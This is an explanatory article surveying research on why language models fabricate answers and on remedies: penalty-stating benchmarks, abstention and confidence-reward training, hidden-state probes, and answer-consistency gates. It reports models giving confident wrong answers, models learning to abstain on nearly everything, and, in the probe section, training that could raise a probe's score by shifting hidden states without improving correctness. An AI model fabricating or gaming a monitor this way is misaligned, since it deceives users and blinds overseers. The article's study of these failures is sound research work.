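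Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may rank that answer below a fair one that contains fabrications. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first despite its much higher error rate. When told that there was no penalty and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

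Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. Like benchmarks, reward models can create an incentive to sound sure. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found an average penalty for hedging of 9 to 31 percentage points. One small reward model preferred a hedged right answer to a wrong answer stated flatly only 24–32% of the time, depending on the dataset. Editing the reward models removed nearly all of the average penalty, so this incentive, at least, looks fixable.

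The scoring argument is about control. It explains why developers might end up with models that answer despite a warning, but it assumes that the model has a usable estimate of q. Kalai and colleagues address the quality of that estimate separately, in a proof about base models. They consider a classifier that must separate valid statements from an equal number of random errors, using only the probabilities the model gives them. The model's error rate must be at least roughly twice the classifier's. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the classifier has little basis for judging those missing from the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a base model should fabricate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The result applies to models that reproduce the probabilities of their training text, so it does not rule out later training that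 turns those errors into abstentions.

### Stating the price of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as some school exams do, and using this format in the main benchmarks. They argue that a special test for fabrication would change little as long as every other test still rewarded guessing.

The *Nature* version tests this on four models, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The table shows the average score with a penalty of 1 for each error, first when the question did not mention scoring and then when it did.

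| Model | Scoring not mentioned | Scoring stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models improved, so they could identify some doubtful answers and act on that information. They also declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. We can't tell from these scores whether the warning or the control was at fault. A model might rank its answers well but be too confident in all of them, which a simple adjustment would correct. It might also rank them badly, in which case changing the threshold wouldn't fix the ranking.

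Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the usual kind of test is closer to real use. Their scheme also makes no allowance for hedged answers, and it penalizes a wrong band and a wrong drug dose equally unless someone sets different penalties. The experiment changed the instructions and not the training, so it doesn't show whether optimizing for such benchmarks would produce a model that fabricates less when nobody mentions a penalty.

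### Training a model to abstain

Training studies support the claim about incentives fairly directly. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers improves accuracy but eliminates abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) found almost no expressions of uncertainty under the same kind of reward. Its own reward typically gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. On one set of questions where a model trained with this reward got nothing right, it expressed uncertainty on 84.5% and fabricated answers to the rest.

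The same reward can also make a model stop answering. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores better. According to *KARL*, the model may then abstain more and more until every attempt in a group is "I don't know", at which point all the rewards are equal and learning stops. *KARL* proposes letting the model explore what it can answer first and adjusting abstention afterwards.

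A fixed penalty also sets a single confidence threshold. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, which may be acceptable in a pub quiz but too low in a pharmacy. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to follow whatever threshold t the user states. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues had failed because the model fabricated at about the same rate whatever target it was given.

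He and colleagues trace the failure to the training method, which takes the difference between each attempt's reward and its group's average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at the Boardwalk question give The Stone Roses and four give "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.5, so each wrong answer is 0.5 below it and each abstention 0.5 above. With a penalty of 9, the differences are 4.5. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets of differences into −1 and +1, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

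They therefore dropped the division. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually multiplied the rewards by a factor that shrinks as t approaches 1. This leaves the best decision unchanged because it scales the rewards for all three outcomes equally.

In tests of a 4-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks, raising the target accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10% and right answers from 55% to 41%. The abstentions were clearly selective, but they also removed about a quarter of the right answers.

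The averages hide that the new training barely helped on factual questions, which matters a great deal for fabrication. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the gap between the accuracy a user asked for and the accuracy the model delivered averaged 26 percentage points after ordinary training and 9 after the new training. On a verified version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, the gap only fell from 39 points to 38. With a larger model, the gap fell from 22 points to zero on AIME but stayed at 37 on SimpleQA.

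On SimpleQA, the training raised the smaller model's error-penalised score from −0.21 to −0.11 because the model answered fewer questions, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions come from missing facts, which leaves a confidence signal with less information to draw on. A model can notice that a calculation has gone badly, but it may produce a wrong name in much the same way as a right one. The training seems to have fixed the control problem it targeted and revealed that the model has a poor warning signal for errors in factual recall.

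### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach trains the warning itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model give an answer together with a confidence c between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (c − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer with 20% confidence earns −0.04.

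One might worry that a model could collect an easy reward by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. It would score 0 − 0 = 0. If it gives an answer with probability q of being right and reports c = q, it expects

q − q(1 − q) = q²

which is higher for better answers. So the reward favours both the best available answer and an accurate report of its chances.

He and colleagues show that this reward is closely related to their own. Suppose the model answers whenever its confidence c exceeds the threshold t, and that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t. Adding these scores over every threshold from 0 to c and doubling the total gives 2yc − c², which equals R. Training for accurate confidence is therefore like training for all thresholds at once. This training does not make the model decline to answer, so someone has to add a rule that withholds answers below a chosen confidence.

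When He and colleagues added such a rule, neither method was consistently better. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the confidence reward gave the better overall score (0.173 against 0.153, averaged over benchmarks), but direct training came closer to the requested accuracy. In a 30-billion-parameter model, direct training did better on both measures. On SimpleQA, the confidence reward improved the smaller model's score but left the larger model's at −0.31, the same as ordinary training. Neither method gave a reliable warning about obscure facts.

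In *REIN* (2026), the model drafts an answer, writes a reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and then answers or abstains. One reward depends on whether the reflection was accurate, and a separate reward depends on the final decision. The method penalises "I don't know" if at least one of several attempts at the question was right. This discourages the model from abstaining when it can reach the answer, but a single correct attempt may be luck, so the rule could also penalise some sensible abstentions.

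### Warnings from hidden states

A developer can also detect the warning directly in the model's hidden states, even if it doesn't appear in the output. A probe could score those states while the model writes and block any answer that scores too low. The commit-abstain policy of Nguyen and colleagues is related, although most of its benefit came from letting models answer more questions.

The AUROCs that Cheang and colleagues measured give a rough idea of what a live probe would catch. Suppose that its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d′ apart. Then

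AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. If the developer accepts losing 10% of the right answers, the probe blocks a share Φ(d′ − 1.28) of the wrong ones. For blind guesses about unfamiliar people, the AUROC was 0.93, which gives about 79%. For errors that draw on real associations, it was 0.69, which gives about 28%. These estimates are close to the 82% and 33% of such questions that the same model refused after training on each kind of error.

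A live probe would therefore miss most errors that come from such associations. Lowering its threshold for blocking an answer would catch more of them, but to block half of these errors, the probe would also have to block about a quarter of the right answers.

Using the probe's score as a training reward can raise the score without making the model's answers more accurate. The score is w·h + b, and training changes the hidden state h, so the model can get a higher reward either by finding the right answer or by shifting h in the direction w while still naming the wrong band. The reward doesn't favour the first over the second. If training produces the shift, fabrications start to receive high scores, and the developer can no longer use the probe to detect them. Rewards based on marked answers take more work but are safer in this respect, because the mark doesn't depend on the hidden states.

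Experiments would have to show how quickly a probe becomes unreliable when its scores are used as a reward, but the speed probably depends on how far training can change the model's hidden states. A sensible precaution is to keep a separate probe and some questions with known answers out of training. If the training probe's scores rise while accuracy on those questions stays flat, the reward is no longer measuring correctness.

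### Checking the answer before it goes out

A second pass checks an answer after the model drafts it. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on the same four models. Each model answered a question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it declined to answer. The table shows the effect when the question did not mention scoring. The error rates were calculated from the published accuracies and scores.

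| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

In three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the errors and between a seventh and a quarter of the right answers. Disagreement between answers is therefore a useful sign of error, and this procedure also ensured that the disagreement controlled the output. The method requires three runs instead of one and lowers accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to use it. It also misses any error that the model makes twice.

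Using another model as the judge does not necessarily solve this. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how confident several judges were when they were wrong. A judge called clef had a confidence of 0.9 or more in only 10% of its errors. For two GPT-6 models, errors were most common at the top of the confidence scale, as were correct decisions. A developer who sent only the cases where the GPT-6 judges were unsure for further review would miss many of their mistakes.

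Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain with an automatic gate. The gate measures three things, each from 0 to 1: how often three answers agree (A), how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded (P), and how many of its content words appear in the supplied text (C). It blocks the answer if

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

is above 0.55. The system also abstains whenever the model itself declines.

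Hintsanen tested it with 50 items on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which are all well behind current models. Ten items were answerable. In the other 40, the supplied text lacked the answer, contradicted itself or came with pressure to answer anyway. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained, as a share of all 50 items.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Gate | Both |
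|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

For both GPT-4o models, the combination did no better than the instruction alone. Like the instruction, it also declined one of the ten answerable items. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the improvement from 6% to 4% is a difference of one item. This test gives little support for Hintsanen's conclusion that the two mechanisms complement each other.

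The gate failed mainly on contradictory evidence, where both GPT-4o models still answered 70% of the items, picking one source and staying with it. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give S = 0.54, just under the limit. Because the gate measures stability and support, it can pass a stable answer with some apparent support, which is the same weakness the consistency check has.

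The combination looks better in another test, with 100 questions and no supplied text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the gate added. But C is automatically zero without a text, so an answer can pass only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. Hintsanen also counted every answer as a fabrication, even if it was true, so a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score. The test included no easy questions without a text, so it can't show whether the gate would also block well-known facts.

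### How often current models fabricate

A benchmark that reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately gives a better picture of current models than accuracy alone. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched one, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. Its main index runs from −100 to 100, where right answers add to the score, wrong ones subtract from it, and abstentions count as zero. This scoring corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, above which a model should answer and below which it should abstain.

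At launch the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. GPT-6 Astra led a later ranking with 44. In the most recent ranking from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Scores have improved a lot in about a year, but the index alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from knowing more and how much from declining to answer at the right time.

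Claude Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong and left only about 10% unanswered or partly answered. When it did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index despite lower accuracy because it fabricates less. It was not among the three most accurate entries, so its accuracy was at most 66%, and its index implies that at most about 12% of its responses were wrong.

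A model can easily achieve a low fabrication rate by declining to answer questions. In an earlier ranking from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer correctly, and perhaps many that it could.
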